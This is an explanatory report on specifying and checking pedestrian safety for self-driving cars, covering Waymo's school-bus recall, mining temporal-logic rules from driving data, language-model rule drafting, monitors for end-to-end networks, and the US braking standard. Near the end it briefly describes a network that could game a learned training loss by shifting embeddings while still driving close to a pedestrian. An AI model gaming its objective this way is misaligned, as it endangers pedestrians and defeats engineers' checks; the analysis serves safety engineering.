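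Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November, so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter and asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation wrote to Waymo about that letter in November. CBS News reported a twentieth citation, issued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

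An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

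Changing the priority of the rules would not have prevented this. The car complied with the formula if "bus signals active" refers to the answer the car received, but violated the formula if it refers to the lights on the bus. The error here came from a person, not from the car's perception.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

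Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the update reduced the problem. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known incident, and almost a year has passed since. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the year that followed, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.6. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency marked the total as confidential.

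## Specification mining and requirements learned from driving data

The rules for a car contain many numbers and definitions that people had to choose, such as the braking limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) or the meaning of "crossing" in a crosswalk rule. Specification mining infers them from recorded behaviour instead. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest using it to turn data, which cover a limited set of examples, into a formal specification that is true or false of any drive, including unrecorded ones.

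### Filling in the blanks in a formula

The simplest kind of mining starts with a template, which is a formula with blanks in place of some of its numbers. An engineer might write

G [ car approaches a crossing pedestrian ⇒ ( gap ≥ d U pedestrian has cleared the lane ) ]

This requires a car that approaches a crossing pedestrian to keep at least d metres away until the pedestrian has cleared the lane. The engineer has settled everything except d, and a program finds d in three steps:

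1. It picks out every recorded encounter to which the template applies.
2. For each encounter, it computes the largest d that makes the formula true, which is the smallest gap before the pedestrian cleared the lane.
3. It takes the smallest of these values, which is the largest d that all the encounters satisfy.

The program looks for the tightest value because loose values are useless. If d is zero, for example, every recording satisfies the formula, even one of a collision.

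Suppose five drivers came within 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 0.4 m of a pedestrian. The first four drives give a minimum distance d of 2.4 m. The fifth driver was careless, and including that drive lowers d to 0.4 m. A car could then pass half a metre from a pedestrian and still comply.

An engineer can guard against this by letting a small share of the drives violate the formula. If one drive in five may violate it, the program ignores the 0.4 m gap and returns 2.4 m again. This assumes that the closest fifth of the drives were mistakes. If the driver at 0.4 m was creeping past at walking pace because the pedestrian had waved him on, the program discards a legitimate drive. If the driver at 2.4 m was careless too, a tolerance of one in five is too small. The gaps alone can't show how many drivers were careless, so somebody has to choose the tolerance instead of d.

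A template with two blanks may have no single tightest answer. An example is the rule "whenever the car is faster than v, the gap is at least d". If a car passes a pedestrian at 30 km/h with a gap of 2.4 m in one drive, and at 5 km/h with a gap of 1 m in another, both drives satisfy the rule with v = 0 and d = 1 m, and also with v = 5 km/h and d = 2.4 m. Neither version implies the other, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

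Some new drives will violate a mined value even if the traffic hasn't changed. If n recorded drives and one new drive come from the same kind of traffic, each is equally likely to have the smallest gap. The new drive then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having a smaller gap than all the recorded ones, which is one in six after five drives and one in 1,000 after 999. With the tolerance, d is the second-smallest of the five gaps, and the probability doubles to one in three. These probabilities are for ordinary drives and don't measure the share of dangerous drives that the rule would catch.

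### Learning the whole formula

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) let a program choose the formula as well as its numbers. They tested this on a simulated robot that moves over a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already had a rule to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. From five demonstrations, the program had to infer that the robot must also visit a drying tile after stepping in water and before recharging. It chose from 930 candidate formulas, some of them absurd, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before it enters the lava.

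The method compares the demonstrations with random behaviour. Let a be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate, and r the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If n demonstrations satisfy the candidate and m do not, its score is

(a / r)ⁿ × ((1 − a) / (1 − r))ᵐ

where the second factor is 1 if m is zero. A candidate scores highly if the demonstrators nearly always satisfy it and random actions rarely would. A rule that almost any behaviour satisfies scores close to 1, however well it fits. The method rules out candidates that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random actions would.

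This score can replace the tolerance. Suppose that a car driven at random would keep a gap of at least 0.4 m in 80% of encounters and at least 2.4 m in 20%. All five drivers kept at least 0.4 m, which gives the 0.4 m rule a score of about 3. Four of the five kept at least 2.4 m, which gives the 2.4 m rule a score of 64, so the method selects that rule and treats the close pass as noise. But if random driving kept 0.4 m in only 30% of encounters, the 0.4 m rule would score about 410 and the method would select it instead. For a robot on a grid, "random" can mean that it is equally likely to move in any direction. Random driving has no equally obvious definition, because a car that steered at random would leave the road within seconds.

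On the grid, the program found exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds. It had to compute r for only 172 of the 930 candidates, because if the same demonstrations satisfy two candidates and one implies the other, the stricter one scores at least as high. The method therefore favours tight rules, as template mining does. The robot could then join the new rule to its old one with "and". By contrast, when the researchers learned a numerical reward for recharging and avoiding lava, and then removed one recharging tile, a robot following that reward went into the lava.

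In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), the running time of inference grows polynomially with the length of a demonstration, rather than exponentially as in a naive version. This helps with long recordings, but the number of candidate formulas remains a problem. The 930 candidates came from four colours and a small grammar, while a specification for a street has to deal with people, vehicles, signals, distances and speeds.

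*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) limits the possible formulas by building each one from three kinds of template. It reports up to 90% similarity to the true rule in a synthetic task and a dinner-table task. For a car, the missing part could matter more than the percentage suggests, because a rule that requires stopping at red lights and keeping in lane is still mostly right if it omits yielding to pedestrians.

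Other methods learn from runs that people have labelled as good or bad. In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) search for a formula's structure with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. They then fit the formula's numerical parameters. Their examples, labelled by experts, were suspicious ship movements and ineffective breaths. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) also treats mining as a classification problem, and describes using the resulting formula to classify recordings and monitor the system.

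### Formulas learned from drivers and passengers

In most studies of driving, a person still chooses the structure of the rule. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (2019) uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas with blanks to represent how people drive, and classifies each pair of a driving situation and an action as "human" or "non-human". A specification of this kind could accept the careless driver who passed at 0.4 m, because his driving is also human. It is more useful for predicting what other drivers will do than for deciding what a self-driving car should do.

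*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) comes closer to the sentence about pedestrians. In one of its two scenarios, a car approaches a woman on a crosswalk, and the traffic rule requires it to stop or slow down enough to let her cross. In the other, a car approaches a stop sign. The researchers simulated a hundred drives for each scenario, all of which complied with the rule, and learned the preferences of individual participants. Because people don't always answer consistently, participants in the stop-sign scenario answered the same questions twice.

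Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, learn from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations and test their method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data. They use weighted STL, in which some parts of a formula count more than others. In a simple version, each part's score is multiplied by a positive weight before "and" takes the smallest. Here are two invented approaches to a crosswalk:

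| Approach | Distance score | Speed score | Result with equal weights | Result with distance weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer but slower | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Further away but faster | +2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

With equal weights, the second approach scores higher. If a passenger prefers the first, the program can reproduce that preference by giving distance a weight of 3. A positive weight can't turn a negative score into a positive one, so no set of preferences can make a drive that breaks the rule acceptable. For the same reason, passengers' preferences can't correct a minimum distance that an engineer has set too low.

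### Common practice, rare collisions and faulty labels

Recordings show what drivers do, which may not be what they should do. Many human drivers in Austin, for example, pass stopped school buses. A program that accepts only rules every recorded driver obeys could not learn "stop for the bus" from that traffic. A program that tolerates some violations could, if most drivers stop. But at a crosswalk where most drivers don't yield, that program would discard the few who do as exceptions and learn not to yield.

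Engineers can instead record only careful drivers. But to pick those drivers, engineers need some standard of careful driving, which is part of what mining was supposed to supply. An engineer who removes the 0.4 m drive because it was careless has already decided that 0.4 m is too close. Mining can then refine that judgement, for example by showing that careful drivers usually keep well over 2 m.

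Nobody needs to label collisions as bad, but they are rare, and even a large number would not settle the value of d because the gap is zero in every collision. If the careful drivers kept at least 2.4 m, every value of d above zero and up to 2.4 m separates the careful drives from the collisions perfectly. A near miss narrows the range only after somebody has labelled it. If an expert calls the 0.4 m pass dangerous, d lies above 0.4 m and no higher than 2.4 m, and the data give no reason to prefer any value in that range.

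Simulators can produce as many near misses as engineers want and repeat the same approach at different speeds until the car hits someone. This gives a much better estimate of where collisions begin. But the estimate depends on how the simulator models brakes, tyres and pedestrians, and engineers can often calculate the boundary directly from the stopping distance.

Many formulas also fit the same recordings. All five drivers may have kept at least 0.4 m from the pedestrian, stayed below 25 km/h and driven in daylight. A program cannot tell from these drives which of the three protected the pedestrian. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) describes the set of candidate formulas as "intractably large (often infinite)". A program can choose one by preferring short formulas, or rules that random behaviour rarely satisfies, but it may choose the wrong one. A better test is to construct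 a drive on which two candidates give different verdicts and ask a person which is right. For example, a car that passes at 3 m and 40 km/h satisfies the distance rule but violates the speed rule.

Errors in the recordings carry over into the formula. If the annotators left out wheelchair users, the program never compares the car's path with theirs, so the mined rule doesn't cover them. If a car's perception system failed to detect a pedestrian, that encounter isn't in the recording, although it may have been the most dangerous of the day. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that their method handles noise, unlike earlier methods for learning formulas from examples. It can tolerate an occasional bad demonstration, but it can't detect that a whole group of people is missing from all the demonstrations.

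### Whether a mined specification has to be exact or readable

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry defend mining specifications for learned components, including perception, arguing that such a component often doesn't need a specification that is exact or that people can read. Perception contracts support both claims. Astorga and colleagues used a program to learn their contracts and judged each one by whether it kept the vehicle safe. If a car can tolerate an error of 5 m and its detector never errs by more than 1 m, a contract that allows errors of up to 2 m works as well as one that allows 4 m, so nobody has to find the exact limit. A program can also check a contract that is too complicated for people to follow.

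This works because people had already written a readable requirement for the whole vehicle, and the program could test the contract against it. There is no higher-level requirement against which to test the one about pedestrians. If mining produces a d of 0.4 m, an engineer can see at once that something is wrong, because the formula contains only one number, in metres. She would probably not notice if the same careless drive had shifted the boundary of a mined rule with hundreds of conditions.

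Mining from ordinary traffic tends to produce a specification that is too lenient, since each additional drive can lower d but never raise it. A monitor that is too lenient accepts dangerous drives without any sign of trouble, whereas one that is too strict gives false alarms, which engineers will notice and can correct.

### Rules drafted by language models

Large language models can now translate traffic law into temporal logic. Because the law sets out what drivers should do, this avoids learning bad habits from recorded driving, but somebody has to check whether the formula means the same as the law.

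In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) did this for 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words each. The benchmarks they took from earlier work had much easier sentences, and the robot instructions they compared with the code averaged 9 words. Four language model set-ups (two models, each at two levels of randomness) produced formulas with the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

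Their system uses these disagreements to improve the drafts. It converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of events, and compares the automata to find sequences that one draft allows and another forbids. A language model then judges which of these sequences fit the law, which should be easier than writing a correct formula, and the drafting models revise their formulas. The system repeats this until all the drafts agree, or until at least three need few corrections and the selected draft is close to another.

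The system produced a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections, and one of those was true of every possible drive. For each of the other 106, the researchers took one of the shortest sequences that violated it. Two researchers judged whether the sequence also broke the law, and a third settled disagreements. They answered yes only if they were sure, and did so for 89 of the 106 sequences (84%).

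The remaining 16% includes cases where the raters were unsure, so it is not quite an error rate. Saha and colleagues stress that the check is only a necessary condition for a correct draft, since it looks at a single violation, so the 84% is not an accuracy rate either. Suppose the law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians, but a draft only forbids hitting a pedestrian while speeding. The violation would show a speeding car hitting somebody, which clearly breaks the law, so the draft would pass even though it allows a car that isn't speeding to hit people.

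A formula that they present as an example of the system's strengths seems to have a gap of this kind. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic permits, and to stay there until it has passed. In the formula, "as quickly as traffic permits" becomes "eventually", so a car that ignores an ambulance and pulls over twenty minutes later, at the end of its trip, satisfies it. The test on one violation could easily miss this, because the violation tested could be a car that never pulls over, which the formula does rule out.

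The models can also agree on a wrong formula, which leaves no differences to examine. The researchers accept this risk because, in their tests, models were much more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. One of the two models that wrote the drafts also judged the sequences, so it may have shared some of the drafts' misreadings.

The most common limitation was vocabulary. The formulas could use only 352 basic statements, such as "the car is stopped", which another language model had drawn up from the code. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists several kinds of behaviour, including speeding and following too closely, but its formula became simply

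G ( ¬ aggressive driving )

This leaves the hard part undefined, as did the rule that described a pedestrian in terms of legs and arms. Distances and speeds also often disappeared because the list had no statement for them. A rule about pedestrians could lose its minimum gap this way.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL), which can express distances and speeds. Language models draft specifications for test scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping into the car's path, rather than for the car's own duties. Before a draft is used, a program checks it and rejects unknown quantities, impossible speeds, and dangers already present before the scenario begins. The program also rejects any clause that requires the car to respond to a danger before it is observable, a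 check that would also be useful for requirements on real cars.

Six language models produced 698 first drafts. The checker rejected 111 of them (16%), including 61 that could not run. It returned the errors to the model, which had up to three attempts at a repair. Repair increased the number of rejected drafts that led to a valid scenario from 3 to 15. A valid scenario had to pass tests that the researchers wrote separately from the specifications, including a test that the car could avoid the collision.

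Most drafts that passed the checker still failed later. Only 152 of the 698 attempts (22%) produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 when the models wrote ordinary program code for the same purpose. Some failures occurred because the recorded street did not suit the scenario. But in 408 of the 543 failures that reached the solver, the solver could not satisfy a clause about the road. Typically, the draft had a road user cross or turn into the car's path but also required that road user to be within the car's road corridor from the start. The checker did not catch these clauses because each was well formed and it tested only form and physical limits.

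The results also varied from one draft to the next. Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of drafts for the same description and the same recorded street. In 52 of the 75 pairs where at least one draft worked, the other failed. An engineer who asks a language model for a pedestrian rule should therefore ask several times and examine the drives on which the answers give different results.

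## Cars driven by a single neural network

To check a rule such as "keep at least 2.4 m from a crossing pedestrian", a monitor needs the pedestrian's position. In a car with separate perception and planning, the monitor can look up that position in the list of objects that perception produces, but a car driven by a single network may not produce such a list.

Several of the methods described so far don't apply to a car driven by a single network. The perception logics that grew out of the Tempe crash compare entries in the list of detected objects from one frame to the next, and a single network may not produce such a list. Perception contracts limit the error in an estimated distance, but the network doesn't have to estimate any distance. *CAMUS* separated detecting all pedestrians from avoiding all detected pedestrians, which only works if one part of the software passes its detections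 to another. A single network turns pixels into a path, with millions of numbers in between that have no assigned meaning. A requirement on the whole car, such as G (distance > Δ), still makes sense because it refers to the true distance, but the car may not supply even an estimate of that distance.

### Which cars work this way

Tesla comes closest to driving a car with a single neural network. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the system in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). One large network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, along with other data, and outputs the car's next action. The system no longer does "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network reduces to roughly two, for steering and acceleration.

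The same network can also output objects, traffic lights and a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Elluswamy says that these auxiliary outputs help with debugging and give some guarantees about safety. But only the control actions move the car, and nothing he describes forces them to agree with the auxiliary outputs. The network could list a pedestrian and still drive at her, or steer around a pedestrian it hadn't listed. A formula about the auxiliary outputs therefore doesn't establish what the car will do.

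One of Tesla's reasons for abandoning separate modules is also an objection to formal specification. Elluswamy argues that engineers can't easily write down what people want from a driver. In his example, a car should cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, but it is hard to assign penalties to the puddle and the oncoming lane. Rulebooks are meant to provide this kind of ranking. The objection is weaker for pedestrians, since almost everyone would agree that hitting a person is worse than driving through a puddle.

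Waymo trains its network as a whole but keeps a list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the parts of its model exchange explicit objects and road features as well as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode a scene in a learned format. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that these explicit objects let engineers who know what is in a scene check whether the perception part found it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects networks that go straight from pixels to steering because their decisions are hard to understand. Waymo uses a separate layer to check every path.

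Other developers combine a single network with something else:

- Wayve, a British company, plans a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo with Nissan and Uber from late 2026, according to Wayve (2026). OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in Wayve, says cars with its software will go on sale in 2027. Wayve promotes a single network, but Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram and could find no details about it. Nissan's driver-assistance prototypes also pair Wayve's software with Nissan's own perception technology, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.
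- NVIDIA uses a single network for the main driving task in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes the same pairing for a planned robotaxi.

Tesla's is the only one of these descriptions with neither an object list that the driving depends on nor a separate safety system. The descriptions and the criticism all come from companies with a commercial interest. Mobileye, a Tesla competitor whose researchers developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), calls a single network for the whole task "an over-kill" in *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*.

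### Testing whole drives

Engineers can test a car in a simulator without looking inside its software, because the simulator keeps track of where everyone is. But many driving rules have the form "if P happens, the car must do Q", and a car can pass thousands of random test drives without P ever happening, which leaves the rule untested.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, present a program that builds scenes in which P is likely to happen. One of their rules is

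(behind bike ∧ safe distance ∧ F in front of bike) ⇒ X (safe distance U in front of bike)

X means "at the next time step". If the car starts behind a bicycle at a safe distance and later gets in front of it, the car must keep a safe distance until it is in front. STADA builds its tests from the part before the arrow:

1. It splits every "or" into three cases (only the left side is true, only the right side, or both), so that the tests cover the different ways in which P can happen.
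2. For each case, it draws up graphs of who has to be where, and when. It discards contradictory ones, such as a graph with a car both ahead of and behind the ego vehicle.
3. It turns each graph into a starting scene in the CARLA simulator. "Near", for example, becomes a distance of 10 to 16 m.
4. It plans varied routes that should bring the vehicles into the later positions.
5. The software under test drives the ego vehicle along its route, while the other vehicles adjust their speed to stay close. An evaluation program then checks the recording.

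The researchers took eight rules from Virginia's traffic law and added a relaxed version of one of them. Together, the rules had 15 physically possible situations to reach. They tried two driving programs, TransFuser++ and Interfuser, with four ways of generating tests:

| Test generator | Situations reached with TransFuser++ | Situations reached with Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
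| Random traffic, ten times as many vehicles | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Random traffic, same number of vehicles | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| ScenicNL, in which a language model writes the scenes | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The comparison is harsh on ScenicNL. The researchers prompted it once per rule, and only three of its eight programs compiled. They counted the missing simulations as empty. They also added the relaxed rule because no generator had brought two vehicles to an intersection at exactly the same time step, and only STADA reached the relaxed version. Without that rule, STADA still leads by 11 to 5 out of 14.

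No generator produced overtaking through the oncoming lane, because both driving programs stayed behind the vehicle in front. STADA can give a trained network a route but can't make the network follow it.

These scores count the situations reached, not how often the car then obeyed the rule. Saha and colleagues illustrate one run in which the car passes a bicycle too closely, but they don't report a violation rate. All the drives used one map, at noon in clear weather, and none of the rules concerns pedestrians. An engineer could add a rule about a person who is waiting at the kerb and later on the crosswalk, but this would still only test the car, not prove that it always obeys the rule.

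CARLA places the pedestrians and litter bins itself, so a litter bin can't be mistaken for a pedestrian when the formula is checked. As with *CAMUS*, the network might still respond differently to real people than to simulated ones.

Tesla's simulator, by contrast, is a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras. Elluswamy showed a replay of an old drive in which the car had come close to a pedestrian. In the replay, a newer driving network moved aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. To score such a replay with a formula, a program would first have to find the pedestrian in the generated video. If it missed the pedestrian, it could score a collision as a pass. Waymo avoids this problem by generating simulated sensor data from a structured description of the scene, which already contains everyone's position.

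### Predicates over internal representations

A predicate is a condition that is true or false at any moment, such as "a pedestrian is near". If the car has no object list, engineers can try to define predicates over the numbers inside a network instead.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. Audi intended it as a standby for a conventional system. The researchers wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". Nobody can define a bend in pixels, so they trained a second, smaller network, called an input property characterizer, to recognise one from images that people had labelled. It takes the values in one of the driving network's last layers as input, rather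 than the image itself, and outputs yes or no.

Let n stand for the values in that layer. A verification tool then has to show that no n in a set S gives both

characterizer(n) = yes and steering(n) = far left

The tool only has to analyse the last few layers, which keeps the problem small. The set S comes from the training images. If one of the values stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in all the training images, the proof assumes it will stay in that range on the road. A monitor in the car gives a warning if the value leaves the range.

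Cheng and colleagues used data from a stretch of German motorway to prove the statement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. They think this is because a network that outputs only a waypoint has, by its last layers, discarded most information that doesn't affect the waypoint.

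The same could happen with pedestrians. If no characterizer can detect from the last layers whether someone is standing in the lane, the driving network's output may well not depend on whether anyone is there. Engineers would want to know that, but they would have no predicate for writing the requirement.

This method produces a proof that depends on the characterizer being right. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image has the property but the characterizer outputs no. The proof skips these images, so its guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Suppose that 1% of images show a pedestrian in the lane and the characterizer misses 5% of those. Then γ is 0.05%, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.95% even though the proof skips one in 20 of the images with a pedestrian in the lane.

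Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the language proposed in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, builds predicates from example images. An encoder, which is a network trained to turn images into embeddings, processes the examples in advance and then each new camera image. The predicate is true if

min ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image, z_g is the embedding of an example, and the minimum is over all the examples. In words, the current view has to be within ε of the most similar example. "Always", "eventually" and "until" work as usual. For the sentence about pedestrians, an engineer might supply pictures of people just in front of the bumper and require G ¬near.

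The paper illustrates this with a robot gripper and the predicate "object not grasped". In four successive frames, the distance to the nearest example is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε at 0.409, the predicate is true in the first three frames and false in the fourth, so "always not grasped" fails with a robustness value of about −0.02. This value is not in metres, so an engineer can't use it to tell how far the gripper is from the object.

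Engineers can choose ε from labelled runs by finding the value that best balances misses against false alarms. For safety, the paper also offers conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits misses without assuming how the distances are distributed:

1. In each of n labelled runs, find the frames where the predicate is really true and record the largest distance among them. Any smaller ε would miss at least one of those frames.
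2. Sort the n recorded distances from smallest to largest.
3. Set ε to the k-th of them, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 40 runs and α at 0.1, k is 37. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of catching every frame in which the predicate is true. A stricter bound needs far more data, because k can't be larger than n. For α to be one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 labelled runs, each with somebody close to the car.

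The researchers tested ETL on a simulated car that moves on a flat surface at constant speed:

| Predicate | How ε was chosen | Share of detections that were right | Share of true frames detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is at the goal | Balance | 87% | 83% |
| Car is at the goal | Conformal | 79% | 93% |
| Car is near the obstacle | Balance | 69% | 94% |
| Car is near the obstacle | Conformal | 70% | 92% |

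The conformal threshold reduced misses for the goal, as intended, but slightly increased them for the obstacle, where misses are more dangerous. The table counts frames, whereas the guarantee is about whole runs, so these figures don't show whether it holds.

The researchers also tested ETL on recordings of real robot arms. Its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. ETL got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings and failed in one where different steps had similar embeddings. The researchers didn't test it on road traffic or pedestrians.

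The monitor gives no warning when a predicate like this is wrong about a pedestrian. If all the example pictures show people on foot, the embedding of a wheelchair user may be further than ε from all of the examples' embeddings. G ¬near then stays true while the car drives towards the wheelchair user. The conformal bound doesn't rule this out. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of runs, the monitor can miss all of them and still catch everything in more than 90% of runs.

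### A separate path checker

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a checker that vetoes unsafe paths. Waymo says its validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. If a checker is instead an ordinary program that applies the safe-distance formula from RSS, engineers may be able to prove that it rejects every path that breaks the formula, even if they don't understand how the driving network works. Such a proof is harder for Waymo's layer, which is itself based on AI.

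Any such proof takes the positions of other road users as given, so the checker has to locate them itself. Lidar can show that something occupies a space without classifying it, which is enough to reject a path through a person standing in the lane. A person on the kerb is harder to handle, because the checker also has to allow for where they may go next. If it made the same allowance for every litter bin and signpost, it would reject most paths. It therefore needs a pedestrian detector, which brings back the original specification problem.

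Like the three sensing systems proposed alongside RSS, the checker's perception and the driving network's must also fail at different times. If the checker shares the perception error that causes half of the network's bad paths, it can prevent at most the other half.

Waymo calls the layer separate, but the driving model that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't explain in either of its two posts what the layer perceives for itself. If the layer relies on the driving model to detect objects, it can't protect a pedestrian the model fails to detect. NVIDIA says its parallel stack provides redundancy in sensing as well as planning, which suggests that its checker has its own perception.

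The proof remains valid even when the checker misses a pedestrian, because it shows only that the path is safe for everyone on the checker's list. When the checker reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car has to abandon a good path, and if it brakes instead, it creates the ghost-braking hazard that SMIRK's developers tried to limit.

### Temporal logic as a training loss

Engineers can also use signal temporal logic (STL) when training the network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which engineers can increase whenever a simulated drive has a negative robustness value.

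A toy example with one parameter shows how this works. A car travels at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who is standing still, and brakes at 6 m/s² once it is x metres away. It needs 8.3 m to stop, so its closest distance is x − 8.3. The requirement is G (distance > 2 m), which gives a robustness value of x − 10.3, and the loss is the size of any shortfall:

| Training step | Braking starts at (x) | Closest distance | Robustness value | Loss |
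|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 m | 0.7 m | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9.5 m | 1.2 m | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.0 m | 1.7 m | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 m | 2.2 m | +0.2 | 0 |

Each extra metre of x reduces the loss by a metre, so training increases x, here by half a metre at a time, until the loss reaches zero. A real network has millions of parameters in place of x, and training estimates how each affects the loss. The score for "always" is the smallest score in a run, so the loss depends only on the moment when the car is closest to the pedestrian.

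Training this way guarantees nothing about drives outside the training set. For example, on a wet road where the car brakes at only 5 m/s², it would need 10 m to stop and would end up half a metre from the pedestrian. The car may even violate the specification on the training drives, because training usually reduces the average loss across drives. If the car comes a metre too close in one drive out of 1,000, the average loss is only a millimetre, and training may produce a network that does this if it makes the other 999 drives smoother. Engineers still have to test or verify the finished network.

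Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, though it doesn't describe them as temporal logic. A penalty based on distance can cover every pedestrian whose position is stored in the simulator. For recorded drives, the positions have to come from labels, and Waymo uses automatic labelling to categorise its recordings. If the labels omit a pedestrian, the network isn't penalised in training for driving close to her.

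If engineers use a learned predicate such as ETL's "near" as a training loss and let training change the encoder, training can reduce the loss by moving the pedestrian's embedding away from the examples while the car keeps driving just as close to her. Keeping the encoder fixed prevents this, but the network may still learn to exploit the encoder's existing mistakes.

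## The US pedestrian-braking standard and requirements defined by tests

A regulator can test whether a car stops for a mannequin without knowing anything about the car's software. In May 2024, the US road regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). Its main pedestrian requirement is that the car brakes by itself and doesn't hit a test mannequin in any of the listed scenes.

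### Six scenes on a test track

The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, has six pedestrian scenes:

| What the mannequin does | Its speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right (contact point a quarter of the way across the car's front) | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult crosses from the right (contact point in the middle) | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
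| Adult crosses from the left (middle) | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crosses from behind two parked cars on the right (middle) | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path, facing away | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walks along the car's path, away from the car | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The contact point is where the car would hit the mannequin if it didn't brake. The mannequin's legs swing while it moves. The driver holds a steady speed until the car warns or brakes, then releases the accelerator and does not press the brake pedal.

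Daylight means at least 2,000 lux at the road surface, and darkness means at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's headlights. Testers run the dark scenes once with low beams and once with high beams, which makes 12 combinations of scene and lighting. The road is dry and almost level, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or fog.

The standard doesn't allow any failed runs. If a car avoids the mannequin in 99% of runs and the runs are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing one run of each combination and a 30% chance of passing ten runs of each.

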